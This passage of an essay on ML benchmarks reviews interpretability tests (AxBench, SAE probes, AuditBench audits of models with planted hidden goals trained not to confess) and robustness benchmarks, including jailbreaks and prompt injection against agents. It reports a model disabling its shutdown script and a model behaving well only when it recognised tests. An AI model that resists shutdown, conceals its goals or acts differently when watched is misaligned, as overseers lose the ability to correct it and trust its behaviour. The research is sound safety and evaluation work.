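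The objection is that a common task forces researchers to settle what counts as an explanation before they know enough to do so. Researchers currently disagree about this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes the scope and standards of mechanistic interpretability as still evolving and distinguishes six research programmes with different goals. "Ambitious" interpretability aims at a complete account of a model's mechanisms, whereas "pragmatic" interpretability judges methods by whether they help with safety tasks. Other programmes study how mechanisms develop during training, or whether models can report on their own computations. A researcher who explains how a circuit arose during training cannot submit that explanation to MIB, which accepts only components, edges and features of a finished model.

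Competition could make this narrowing worse. If reputations and funding had depended on CPR alone, groups would have had good reason to build circuits that outperform the model they are supposed to explain. Translation researchers also adopted a flawed score early, but they later used human ratings to find where it failed. Interpretability researchers cannot check a good CMD score against the true mechanism of an ordinary language model, so a flaw in the metric could go unnoticed for much longer.

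The main obstacle, though, is the lack of an agreed correct answer, rather than the field's age. Speech recognition was also immature in 1985, but its researchers could compete because everyone accepted the transcript. Interpretability won't get an equivalent unless researchers look for one. MIB's organisers avoided the worst version of the problem by keeping CPR and CMD separate and declining to name a winner. Critics could then make their disputes over overshooting and missed errors precise by calculating how the same circuits did on another score.

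For now, MIB is better at refuting accounts of a model than at confirming them. If researchers patch the features that supposedly represent a carried 1 and the sum doesn't change as predicted, something in the account is wrong. A predicted change is weaker evidence, because the account may be right or a flexible method may have supplied the carry itself. Zhang and colleagues likewise treat their own test, whether a circuit reproduces the model's errors, as necessary but not sufficient for a good circuit. The top account on a leaderboard has so far only passed more of the tests that people thought to include, though its rank encourages readers to take it as the best explanation.

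## Interpretability: scoring what a method helps people find or change

Disputes over scores such as CPR and CMD persist because nobody has the correct account of an ordinary model's internals. One reply is that a benchmark doesn't need one, because organisers can score practical results without settling what makes a good explanation. For example, they can test whether a method helps people change a model's behaviour, recognise harmful requests in new data or find a hidden flaw.

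The organisers of Ruberg's contest in medical statistics, which Donoho cites, hid subgroups of patients in artificial data so that they could check any entry against the truth, whatever statistical method the entrant had used. But a method that finds planted subgroups helps with real clinical trials only if the real subgroups resemble the planted ones. Interpretability researchers who plant a flaw in a model and ask others to find it can also check the answers, but a method that finds planted flaws may not find the flaws that models have without planting.

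### Steering a model towards a concept

Steering a model means pushing its output towards a concept, for example by making it mention the Golden Gate Bridge while it still answers the user's question. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for steering a model and for detecting a concept in text. Its 500 concepts came from the labels of existing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for two sizes of Gemma 2. SAEs are networks that split a model's activations into features. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which contained it. The detection test included misleading examples, which used a word related to the concept in a different sense.

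Their simplest internal method, difference-in-means (DiffMean), takes the average activations on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it:

w = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

To detect the concept in new text, researchers calculate how far the activations point in the direction w. To steer the model, they add a multiple of w to its activations as it generates text.

A language model gave each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with 2, 1 and 2 points scores 3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2), or 1.5, and a zero on any of them makes the final score zero. This matters because stronger steering makes a model worse at following instructions. For detection, the researchers used the AUROC, which is the probability that a method gives a higher score to a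 random text with the concept than to a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | How it works | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Gives a language model written instructions | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of added weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | Subtracts average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
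| Linear probe | Learns a direction for detection | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE | Uses the feature with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, with examples | Uses the feature that best fits the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Bag of words | Counts words and ignores the model | 0.914 | Not applicable |

SAEs did worse than subtracting two averages on both tasks, and prompting was far ahead at steering. Part of the problem was the labels, which a language model had written. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose a feature, the SAEs' detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but their steering did not improve. The linear probe is even clearer evidence that doing well at detection doesn't mean doing well at steering, because it was among the best methods at detection and among the worst at steering.

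Without using the model's activations, the bag-of-words program did almost as well at detection as the best internal methods, because it could exploit statistical patterns in machine-written text. A high detection score is therefore weak evidence that a method has found how the model represents a concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebutted this finding in *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled SAE features by matching them to the tags users had put on posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Steering with the best-matched features came close to AxBench's result for LoRA but stayed below prompting. Randomly chosen features with their old labels still did about as badly as Wu and colleagues had reported, so a change in the scoring procedure cannot explain the improvement.

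However, the two sets of results are not directly comparable, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only concepts for which the SAE had a well-matched feature, and prompting also worked better on these concepts than on the original ones. They showed that SAEs can steer a model well towards some concepts, but not that a user can pick any concept and expect an SAE to have a suitable feature. They also found cases where the judge gave text no points for a concept it plainly contained. Because both groups used the same score, their dispute was about which features and labels to use, the kind of exchange the coordination premise predicts.

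### Recognising harmful requests in new data

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a task that people would care about even without an interest in interpretability. The team had invested heavily in SAEs but had no list of a model's true features to compare them with. It reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible.

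The task was to tell harmful requests to a chatbot from harmless ones. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into complying. Some harmless requests looked dangerous, such as an instruction to repeat a harmful request in capital letters without carrying it out. The researchers trained their classifiers on about 4,000 examples and tested them on almost as many from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

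They expected SAEs to do well on the new data. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the model's activations, so it has many chances to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples. A probe restricted to a few meaningful SAE features should have fewer.

Instead, the linear probe did better, with a perfect AUROC on familiar data and about 0.999 on the new data. A probe using one SAE feature could not fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

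The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations, to see whether the SAEs had discarded anything useful. Using the original SAEs' reconstructions lowered the AUROC by 0.002 on familiar test data and by 0.048 on the new data, so a test on familiar data alone would have missed most of the loss.

The SAE did help the researchers find a flaw in their data, which counts in its favour. Early on, they saw that one of the features that best separated the two groups responded to question marks, and realised that only their harmless examples contained questions. They cleaned the data before training the final probes. Without the SAE, they might have missed the problem, and the linear probe might have learned to rely on question marks. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found such faults about as well with simpler methods.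 In their tests, SAE probes sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain.

In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers, who had wanted SAEs to do well, recall that promising results first misled them, then disappeared each time they looked hard for a strong baseline. A leaderboard that compared SAEs only with each other could have shown steady progress throughout, without revealing that a method that needed much less compute was better.

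### How the results changed priorities

Smith and colleagues announced that their team would give SAE research lower priority. They speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but said they did not consider them useless and would keep them as a tool. The team planned to work on other topics, including comparing models and studying models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive.

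Their own result alone had not persuaded the team. They also cited Wu and colleagues' findings on steering, Kantamneni and colleagues' findings on probes, and a third group's poor results using SAEs to remove knowledge from a model. Each failure was weak evidence against SAEs, since they might have been badly suited to that task. The team was more concerned that successes were so hard to find, which it would not expect if SAEs were a large step forward.

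Later in 2025, Neel Nanda and others on the team turned this experience into a general policy in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They wrote that they had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and few active features. They could improve that trade-off, but they did not know how accurate a reconstruction had to be or what they could conclude from a partial improvement. In hindsight, they thought they would have progressed much faster by measuring results on practical tasks.

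This is good evidence that test results can redirect research. The practical tests moved the team away from a disappointing method, although an easily computed score had helped keep it working on that method for months. The evidence for common tasks in the strict sense is weaker. AxBench is a shared benchmark, but the test on harmful requests had no outside organiser or competitors, and the team chose the data and baselines itself. Agreement between several groups using different tasks probably persuaded the team more than many entries on one leaderboard would have.

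### Finding a planted flaw

Google DeepMind's policy paper describes an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025) that tests understanding more directly. They fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who did not know the goal tried to extract it. Google DeepMind lists extracting a hidden goal as one of the tasks for which SAEs have proved useful. But an experiment on one model cannot show which tools work in general.

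Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with planted flaws from Meta's Llama 3.3. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret loyalty to a country, and planted each in two ways. They trained some models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents that described fictional tests in which it appeared. Many of the models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, again in two ways. Both used examples of evasive answers alongside demonstrations of the behaviour. The second also penalised confessions, and produced models that were harder to question.

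An AI agent acted as the auditor. It could chat with the model and, in most tests, use one other tool. It then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and a language model counted the audit as a success if any of them was right. The agent repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
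| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many replies whose opening words a helper model supplied | 51.6% |
| Many messages that the model wrote as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Many continuations of plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. In each, a helper model writes varied prompts, runs them and gives the agent the results. When the agent had to use the same techniques without this help, it did no better than with ordinary chat. SAEs helped little on any type of model. Tools that use the internals did help with the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. On those models, the average success rate with five such tools was 46.9 per cent, against 40.2 per cent without them.

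The overall rates hide large differences between behaviours. The agent found excessive deference to users in 17 of 64 runs with ordinary chat and in 41 with Petri's transcripts. For a behaviour related to animal welfare, it succeeded in 60 runs with ordinary chat but only 37 with the transcripts. It would help an auditor more to know which tool works best for each flaw than to know which has the best average.

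These scores measure a tool and an agent together. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools revealed useful evidence when tested alone but did not help the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. The agent used them too little, failed to separate the evidence from noise, or did not turn it into a correct guess. A stronger model or a human expert might get more from the internal tools, so the ranking of tools could change as agents improve.

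### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training, because planting it leaves traces. Results from AuditBench support this. With the best tool, the agent found 86.6 per cent of the flaws in one group of models trained on documents and 82.6 per cent in the other. Its overall rate was 58.0 per cent, which implies that it found only about 31 per cent in models trained on conversations to have the same behaviours. Nobody knows which way of planting flaws produces models most like those with natural flaws.

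Natural flaws could also be easier to find, since developers do not normally train a model to deny its faults. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to do this to imitate a more capable model that hides its intentions. The objection therefore shows only that success rates on planted flaws are poor predictors of success on natural ones, not that they are too high. Tools that helped the agent with the easier models often made it worse on the harder ones, so rankings of tools may not be reliable either, although rankings on ImageNet were.

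Google DeepMind's team shares some of these doubts. It warns that researchers who study specially constructed models can easily end up investigating quirks that the most capable models do not have. It still recommends planted goals when researchers have a clear reason to use them.

The team's main example of a useful result is a natural case, the testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In Anthropic's usual tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When researchers led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a vector representing this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not do better.

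This case had no known correct answer to check against. The model might have behaved badly because it no longer recognised the test, or because the intervention had disrupted it in some other way. Google DeepMind calls this a core difficulty of such work. When a flaw has been planted, auditors can at least find out whether they were right, so researchers need both kinds of case.

### Winning without understanding the model

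Someone who steers a model with a prompt learns nothing about its internal computations, so if prompting scores highest, the top-ranked method on an interpretability leaderboard involves no interpretability.

Google DeepMind's team accepts this outcome. It advises researchers to try the simplest methods first and to develop new ones only where those fail. In one of the team's own projects, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of mathematics problems and was told that requesting the next problem would lead to its shutdown. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which could have been a sign of self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. They explained the behaviour and tested the explanation without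 examining any activations.

A practical task can also test an explanation of a model's internals, if the explanation makes a prediction that would otherwise be surprising. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses requests, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests. Such tests are harder to turn into a competition than steering, because different explanations predict different things. If an account of refusal and an account of arithmetic each pass their own test, the results don't show which account is better.

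Defenders of internal methods can reply that AxBench leaves out the conditions that favour those methods. Wu and colleagues note that users can get around prompts with jailbreaks, but the benchmark does not score resistance to this. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair rival, because developers train models to follow instructions. That is a reason to be lenient when judging progress in interpretability, but not when choosing a method to use. A better response is to look for important problems on which simple methods fail. Models' awareness of being tested may be one such problem, since it is hard to write test data realistic enough to fool a capable model. Organisers should still include the simple methods to check whether they fail.

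If black-box methods keep scoring highest, the common task will still measure progress in steering or auditing, which is valuable in itself. But it would give less support to the transfer premise for interpretability, because the score would track progress in a different field.

### Proxy tasks and curiosity

Nanda and colleagues call such a practical test a proxy task, because it stands in for a larger goal that researchers cannot yet study, such as detecting deception in future AI systems. For each proxy task, they ask whether success would persuade them that they were closer to the goal. They also warn that researchers can overfit to a proxy. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions, but would miss a model that deceives people strategically. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways the proxy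 could diverge from the goal.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports their approach, objects that they never explain how a researcher would notice that a proxy had stopped tracking its goal. Barez and colleagues list this "proxy fidelity problem" among the field's open problems. Translation researchers could compare a failing metric with new human ratings, but nobody can compare a present-day test with the behaviour of models that do not yet exist. Researchers can vary how they plant flaws, or check whether methods that find planted flaws also find natural ones discovered later, but these checks cover only the kinds of flaw already known.

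Another objection is that the demand for measurable results discourages basic science. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard argues that open-ended curiosity often drives important discoveries. He doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would be useful. In a later reply, he says that early AI researchers were trying to understand cognition, and that the rise of deep learning paused that effort in favour of measures that were easier to read. He concedes that it is easy to find support for such a theory in hindsight. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from small, practical steps.

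Google DeepMind's policy paper suggests that researchers explore freely for a fixed period and then look for a task that could show whether they have found something real. The team aims for two weeks but says the best length varies. Researchers do not have to choose the task in advance, but if they cannot find one after a serious attempt, they should usually move on.

Lindsey considers objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research. His team's work on Sonnet 4.5 began by wondering what would happen if they steered a model towards thinking it was in real use. In another project, researchers asked what a chatbot's "assistant" character is. They explored for a month or two without a clear goal and eventually found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. Only then could they ask whether strengthening it would make the model resist jailbreaks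 without losing other abilities. Nanda and colleagues accept that the assistant-character project might not have succeeded if it had started with a task. They attribute the team's success partly to good judgement and partly to early access to new models, which still have much to discover in them, and doubt that most researchers have the same advantages.

A common task is compatible with this kind of work if researchers can enter it after making a discovery. Anyone can run a new steering method on AxBench, whatever led them to develop it. A common task conflicts with this work when publication or funding requires a high score, because a project like the one on the assistant character has nothing to submit for its first two months.

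## Robustness: worst cases and changed data

Robustness looks easier to score than interpretability, because anyone can check whether a model answered "cat" when shown an altered photograph of a cat. Deciding which altered photographs to test is harder. Researchers use "robustness" to mean both performance in the worst case and performance on changed data, and the choice of photographs is hard in different ways for each.

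Adversarial robustness is how well a model performs when an opponent makes the worst change the rules allow. It has an exact definition, but nobody can calculate it exactly for a large network. Robustness to changed data is how well a model performs on inputs from new conditions, such as different weather, cameras or places. Accuracy on any given collection of new images is easy to calculate, but researchers have not agreed which collections should count.

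### The worst allowed change

The definition starts from the expected error but lets an opponent alter each input first:

R_adv(f) = E[max ℓ(f(X + δ), Y)], where the maximum is over every δ in Δ

Here δ is a change to the input and Δ is the set of allowed changes. Digital images usually store each pixel's colours as values from 0 to 255, and the most common rule allows the opponent to raise or lower each value by up to 8. The changes are meant to be small enough that the correct label Y stays the same.

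*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the share of test images that a model labels correctly under every allowed change. Calculating it exactly is intractable in general, even for some single-layer networks. Researchers therefore estimate it by running attacks, programs that search for an allowed change that makes the model fail. A successful attack proves that the model fails on that image. If an attack doesn't succeed, a better one still might, so measured robust accuracy is always at least as high as the true figure for those images.

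Suppose a defended model labels 850 of 1,000 unaltered images correctly. One attack alters 250 of those images so that the model mislabels them, which leaves 600 correct and a measured robust accuracy of 60 per cent. A stronger attack causes errors on another 150, and the figure falls to 45 per cent although the model hasn't changed. Its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 45 per cent. A rival that scored 50 per cent under the first attack and 48 per cent under the second would move from second place to first.

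More test images would not correct this error, because a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is, however many images are tested. A group can therefore climb the ranking either by making its model more robust or by making the model harder for the standard attacks to search, and the score alone does not show which it did.

Sealing the test data does not solve the problem either, because an opponent chooses each change to suit a particular model. An organiser who alters images in advance measures performance on those images, which may be far from the worst case for a model built later.

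### Defences that failed under new attacks

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-examined nine defences from papers that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. All nine papers claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model, and none offered a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on hiding the signal that the usual attacks use to find harmful changes to the input, but those changes still existed. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

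On CIFAR-10, four of these defences kept an accuracy of between 0 and 9 per cent. Two on ImageNet fell to 0. (Some papers had combined their defence with another one, and these figures are for the new defence alone.) The best CIFAR-10 result, 47 per cent, came from adversarial training, one of the two methods without the flaw. It trains a network on altered images, choosing the weights θ that minimise an estimate of the worst-case error itself:

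min over θ of E[max ℓ(f_θ(X + δ), Y)]

The new attacks did not contradict what the developers of adversarial training had claimed for it.

Athalye and his colleagues also listed five warning signs of the flaw. One is that an attacker who knows less about the model does better than one who knows more, which should not happen if both attacks work properly. They cautioned that the signs might miss some cases. Four years later, *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reported a trend of treating defences with none of the five signs as sound, even though a defence can have the flaw without showing any of them.

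Researchers did improve their tests by using adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then studied thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, almost all of which the developers had already tested with adaptive attacks. They got past all thirteen and found that most added no robustness over a baseline model.

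The team chose the papers to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not give a failure rate for published defences in general. However, the team made its selection before knowing how the attacks would turn out. Every group had published its code or supplied it on request, and in all but one case the developers acknowledged that the new attacks worked. Here, code sharing helped other researchers refute results rather than build on them.

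These failures are much worse for the replication premise than the drops in accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet test sets, which hardly changed the models' ranking. A stronger attack can reduce one defence's accuracy to zero and barely change another's, so an engineer may learn nothing about which defence to use from a ranking based on the published figures.

### RobustBench

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences. But a common task needs a test that the organisers can apply to every entry in the same way.

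RobustBench is a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. Its organisers test each entry with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks run in sequence, each on the images the model still classifies correctly after the previous ones. The attacks need no manual tuning, and they gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for almost all the models. The organisers exclude some kinds of model, including those that make random choices, because these tend to make standard attacks fail without being more robust. They accept that this compromise may bias the leaderboard, since a sound defence of an excluded kind cannot enter.

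The organisers also invite outsiders to attack the entries, and publish the lowest robust accuracy that anyone finds for each, because AutoAttack alone can overestimate robustness. For one defence, whose developers had reported 52.4 per cent, AutoAttack gave 18.50 per cent, and the figure fell to 7.40 per cent when the organisers adapted one of its four attacks to the model. AutoAttack now prints a warning when its results follow the pattern that revealed the problem with this model.

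The standard test seems much more reliable for the leading entries. In 2021 the top three on CIFAR-10 had robust accuracies of 66.56, 65.87 and 64.58 per cent, and the developers' additional attacks had lowered AutoAttack's figures by at most 0.06 points. On an older model that researchers had attacked many times, the two best attacks differed by only 0.03 points. If the attacks had missed many harmful changes, their results would probably have varied more. This agreement is not proof, because all the attacks could miss the same changes.

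The rankings also hold up reasonably well on new images under the same rules. Croce and colleagues measured robust accuracy on several variants of CIFAR-10 and found a clear positive correlation with robust accuracy on the original. However, Athalye and colleagues cite evidence that training against one type of small change to an image gives only limited protection against others, and RobustBench keeps separate leaderboards for different types.

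Scores have risen since the benchmark launched in October 2020. An entry from that month had a robust accuracy of 65.87 per cent on CIFAR-10, and the best is now 75.28 per cent. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 entries with ordinary models that had no adversarial training. The table gives the most robust entry on each of four leaderboards.

| Test | Largest allowed change | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
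|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps per colour value | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | A limit on the combined size of all the changes | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8 steps per colour value | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4 steps per colour value | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

All four entries use the technique from *MeanSparse* (2024), which researchers apply to a network after adversarial training. The technique does not make an ordinary network robust. Croce and colleagues had already observed in 2021 that the best entries were enhanced versions of adversarial training. The leaderboard has therefore supported the cumulative improvement that the coordination premise predicts, but within one family of methods. It may also have slowed, since its newest model dates from 2024.

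Ranking models by robust accuracy alone doesn't show how much accuracy they lose on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 41 CIFAR-10 entries with ordinary models of exactly the same design, and the robust models were on average 7.9 points less accurate on unaltered images. For the 30 ImageNet entries, the difference was 8.5 points. He took the ordinary models' figures from published sources, so differences in training may account for some of the gap.

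Whether robustness is worth the loss of accuracy on unaltered images depends on how often attackers appear. Suppose the best ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong and all mistakes are equally bad. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 steps, the most robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers alter more than about 7 per cent of the images. On ImageNet the threshold is about 16 per cent. If mistakes under attack do more harm than others, as they might at a security checkpoint, the robust model is worthwhile at a lower rate of attack.

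### What a certificate adds

Some methods can prove that no allowed change will alter a model's answer for a particular image. The share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that have such a proof, called a certificate, is a lower bound on its robust accuracy. Later attacks cannot reduce this bound if the proofs are sound and the attacks use only allowed changes.

In the earlier example, attacks showed that the first model's robust accuracy was at most 45 per cent and its rival's at most 48 per cent. If certificates cover 30 per cent of the images for the first model and 35 per cent for the rival, the order remains uncertain, because the true figures could be 44 per cent for the first model and 36 per cent for the rival. If certificates cover 46 per cent for the rival, it is certainly more robust on this test set, because the first model cannot exceed 45 per cent.

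Certificates are rarely that tight. Croce and colleagues leave them out of RobustBench because they often significantly underestimate robustness, especially for models that were not trained for certification. A method that tightens certificates can raise a model's certified score without changing the model's behaviour. The slow progress in the certified robustness graph that Jessica Hullman described may therefore reflect the difficulty of both proving and achieving robustness.

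A certificate also covers only the changes in Δ. It addresses the objection that attacks may be too weak, but it gives no reason to think that Δ contains the changes that matter.

### Whether the allowed changes match real threats

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that the rules used to test defences usually do not match real attacks. They found much the same rules in well over fifty papers on defences, with the attacker receiving a random example from the data and allowed to make only a small change to it. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make unnoticeable changes, and did not find a compelling case.

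Real attackers tend to have more freedom. People who illegally stream a boxing match can make obvious changes to the picture to get it past an automatic copyright filter, because their viewers will put up with them. Spammers design their images from scratch, so the images don't have to resemble an original. A vandal who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, and the cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubt that a sign detector should give up accuracy on ordinary signs to gain robustness to tiny alterations.

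The usual measure of how much an image has been altered is also a poor guide to what people notice. Moving a whole image sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, but it changes the values of many pixels and can count as a large alteration.

Robust accuracy is also an average, taken over images that the attacker did not choose, after the worst change has been made to each. Croce and colleagues found that robustness varied greatly between categories, and that under the most common rule models did particularly badly on deer. An attacker who could choose the image could pick one that is easy to attack and succeed almost every time, even against a model with a robust accuracy of 75 per cent.

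Defenders of testing against small changes can reply that robustness to them is a minimum requirement. If an attacker can make every change in Δ and others too, a model's robust accuracy against that attacker cannot be higher than its robust accuracy for Δ alone. Croce and colleagues therefore call this kind of robustness necessary but not sufficient. This is a good reason to distrust a model with a low score, but the model that does best against small changes may still do worse than its rivals when attackers have more freedom.

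Researchers also study adversarial robustness for reasons other than security. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that an adversary can often reduce a model with better-than-human accuracy to the level of random guessing. This suggests that people and machines make these decisions in very different ways, and closing the gap in robustness would be progress that ordinary accuracy does not measure. A researcher with this aim does not need a realistic attacker. RobustBench scores can therefore be better evidence of how a network processes images than of whether a product is secure, and the benchmark's organisers say explicitly that a good score does not guarantee safety in use.

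### Language models and human attackers

With language models, researchers have mostly chosen realistic threats and given up the exact definition. For example, they study whether any prompt can make a chatbot produce harmful text. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this has made progress harder to achieve and to measure, and warn that another decade of research may produce little progress.

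Attacks on language models are harder to score than attacks on image classifiers, because a wrong label is easy to identify but "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers often ask another language model to judge the replies, and many of these judges count any reply other than a refusal as a successful attack, even when its content is harmless. A defence that filters replies in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score while letting through the harmful replies that the judge also misses. Researchers also have to check that a defended model is still useful, which depends on what people want from it.

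Attacks on chatbots have no natural limit on how the input may be changed. In image tests, the rule that changes must be small has some justification, because a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. A chatbot should not produce certain content whatever the user types, so researchers usually allow any input. The attacker's goal is still sometimes clear. When a model works as an agent, for example, researchers can check whether hidden instructions in a document made it send an email that its user had not requested. They then have an answer key for the outcome, but no list of all the documents an attacker might write.

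Rando and colleagues also report, on evidence from 2024, that human experts still found better attacks on language models than automated methods did. For image classifiers, automated methods had found the better attacks. If people are the stronger attackers, a benchmark that uses only automated attacks will overstate a language model's robustness. There is also no close equivalent of AutoAttack that an organiser could apply to every language model.

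A contest with human attackers could supply stronger tests, but its scores would be harder to compare. How far a model's score falls depends on who takes part, how long they try and what they can win. A model that one group attacked for a day may look more robust than one that another group attacked for a month. To rank models fairly, organisers would need to ensure that each model faced similar effort in the same contest. Time limits are a problem even when attacks are automated. The NeurIPS conference hosted contests to find robust image models in 2017 and 2018, and Croce and colleagues note that these could identify only the best defences at the time because of their deadlines.

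Later attackers can also study a defence after its developers have finished it. Gilmer and colleagues observe that whichever side moves second has the advantage, since developers can train a model against any fixed method of attack. Repeating the contest on the same model would help, but many leading language models are available only through their companies. The companies may update the models without saying so, so researchers who get a different result later may be testing a different model.

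Newer models seem harder to attack, and many people in the field take this as a sign of progress. Rando and colleagues allow that this may be true of the average attempt but see little improvement in the worst case. If a company reduces the success rate of attacks from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, someone who makes 300 independent attempts still has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The improvement is valuable if it deters casual misuse, but not if a single success would be a disaster.

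They recommend that scientific work return to narrow, formal problems, such as the small pixel changes that image researchers studied. For practical security, they think demonstrating a serious weakness is worthwhile even when nobody can quantify it. They also discuss the opposing view that research became harder to measure because it finally took up problems that matter. A narrow problem gives scores that researchers can compare, but Gilmer and colleagues' objection applies to it from the start, while a realistic problem may give no ranking that still holds after the next attack.

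### Changed data and ImageNet-C

A dirty camera or a change in the weather involves no opponent, so researchers only have to collect images from the new conditions and count the correct answers. Two groups with the same images will therefore agree on a model's accuracy.

ImageNet-C, one of the best-known tests of this kind, contains ImageNet test images with artificial corruptions such as noise, blur, simulated fog and snow, and digital compression. RobustBench's leaderboards for similar corruptions score each model by its average accuracy across corruption types and severity levels.

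The average depends on which corruptions the benchmark includes. Suppose one model is right on 80 per cent of noisy images and 40 per cent of foggy ones, while another is right on 58 per cent of each. The first has the higher average, 60 per cent to 58, but a company whose cameras work in fog should choose the second. If the organisers replaced noise with a second kind of fog, the order would probably reverse.

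Researchers have no complete list of conditions to sample from. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) calls measuring robustness to every possible corruption an "ill-posed" problem, because the problem has no formal description. Researchers can describe artificial fog exactly, since a program produces it, but they cannot describe exactly how next year's photographs will differ from this year's.

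### Effective robustness

A model can also do better on changed data simply because it is better overall. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tries to separate this effect from robustness. Safety benchmarks have a similar problem when their scores track general capability.

In their example, model A is right on 80 per cent of the standard test images and 75 per cent of the changed ones, while model B is right on 90 and 76 per cent. B is slightly more accurate on the changed images, but it loses 14 points and A loses only 5. They fitted a curve, β, to the results of ordinary models, which gives the accuracy on changed data that one would expect from a model's standard accuracy. Effective robustness is the difference between the actual and the expected figure:

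ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is accuracy on the changed data. Suppose ordinary models with a standard accuracy of 80 per cent usually get 68 per cent on the changed images, and those with 90 per cent usually get 80. Then A has an effective robustness of 7 points and B of −4.

Someone who has to choose between the two models for use on the changed images should still choose B. Taori and colleagues therefore added a second measure, relative robustness, for methods that are supposed to make an existing model more robust:

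τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

where f is the original model and f′ is the model after the method has changed it. A useful method should score above zero on both measures.

They tested 204 ImageNet models, including 86 that developers had specifically tried to make robust, under 213 conditions. These included artificial corruptions like those in ImageNet-C and seven kinds of natural change, tested with unmodified photographs and video frames. People had checked the labels of the natural test sets, so an ideal model should not have done much worse on them.

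Accuracy on the standard ImageNet test predicted accuracy on new image collections very well. For ordinary models, the fit was almost perfect on the rebuilt ImageNet images (an r² of 1.00) and close on a set of objects in varied scenes (0.95). It was looser on one of two collections of video frames (0.83), whose categories did not match ImageNet's well. Robustness to artificial changes was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. An engineer choosing a model for new photographs would usually have done better to use the ordinary ImageNet ranking than one based on artificial corruptions.

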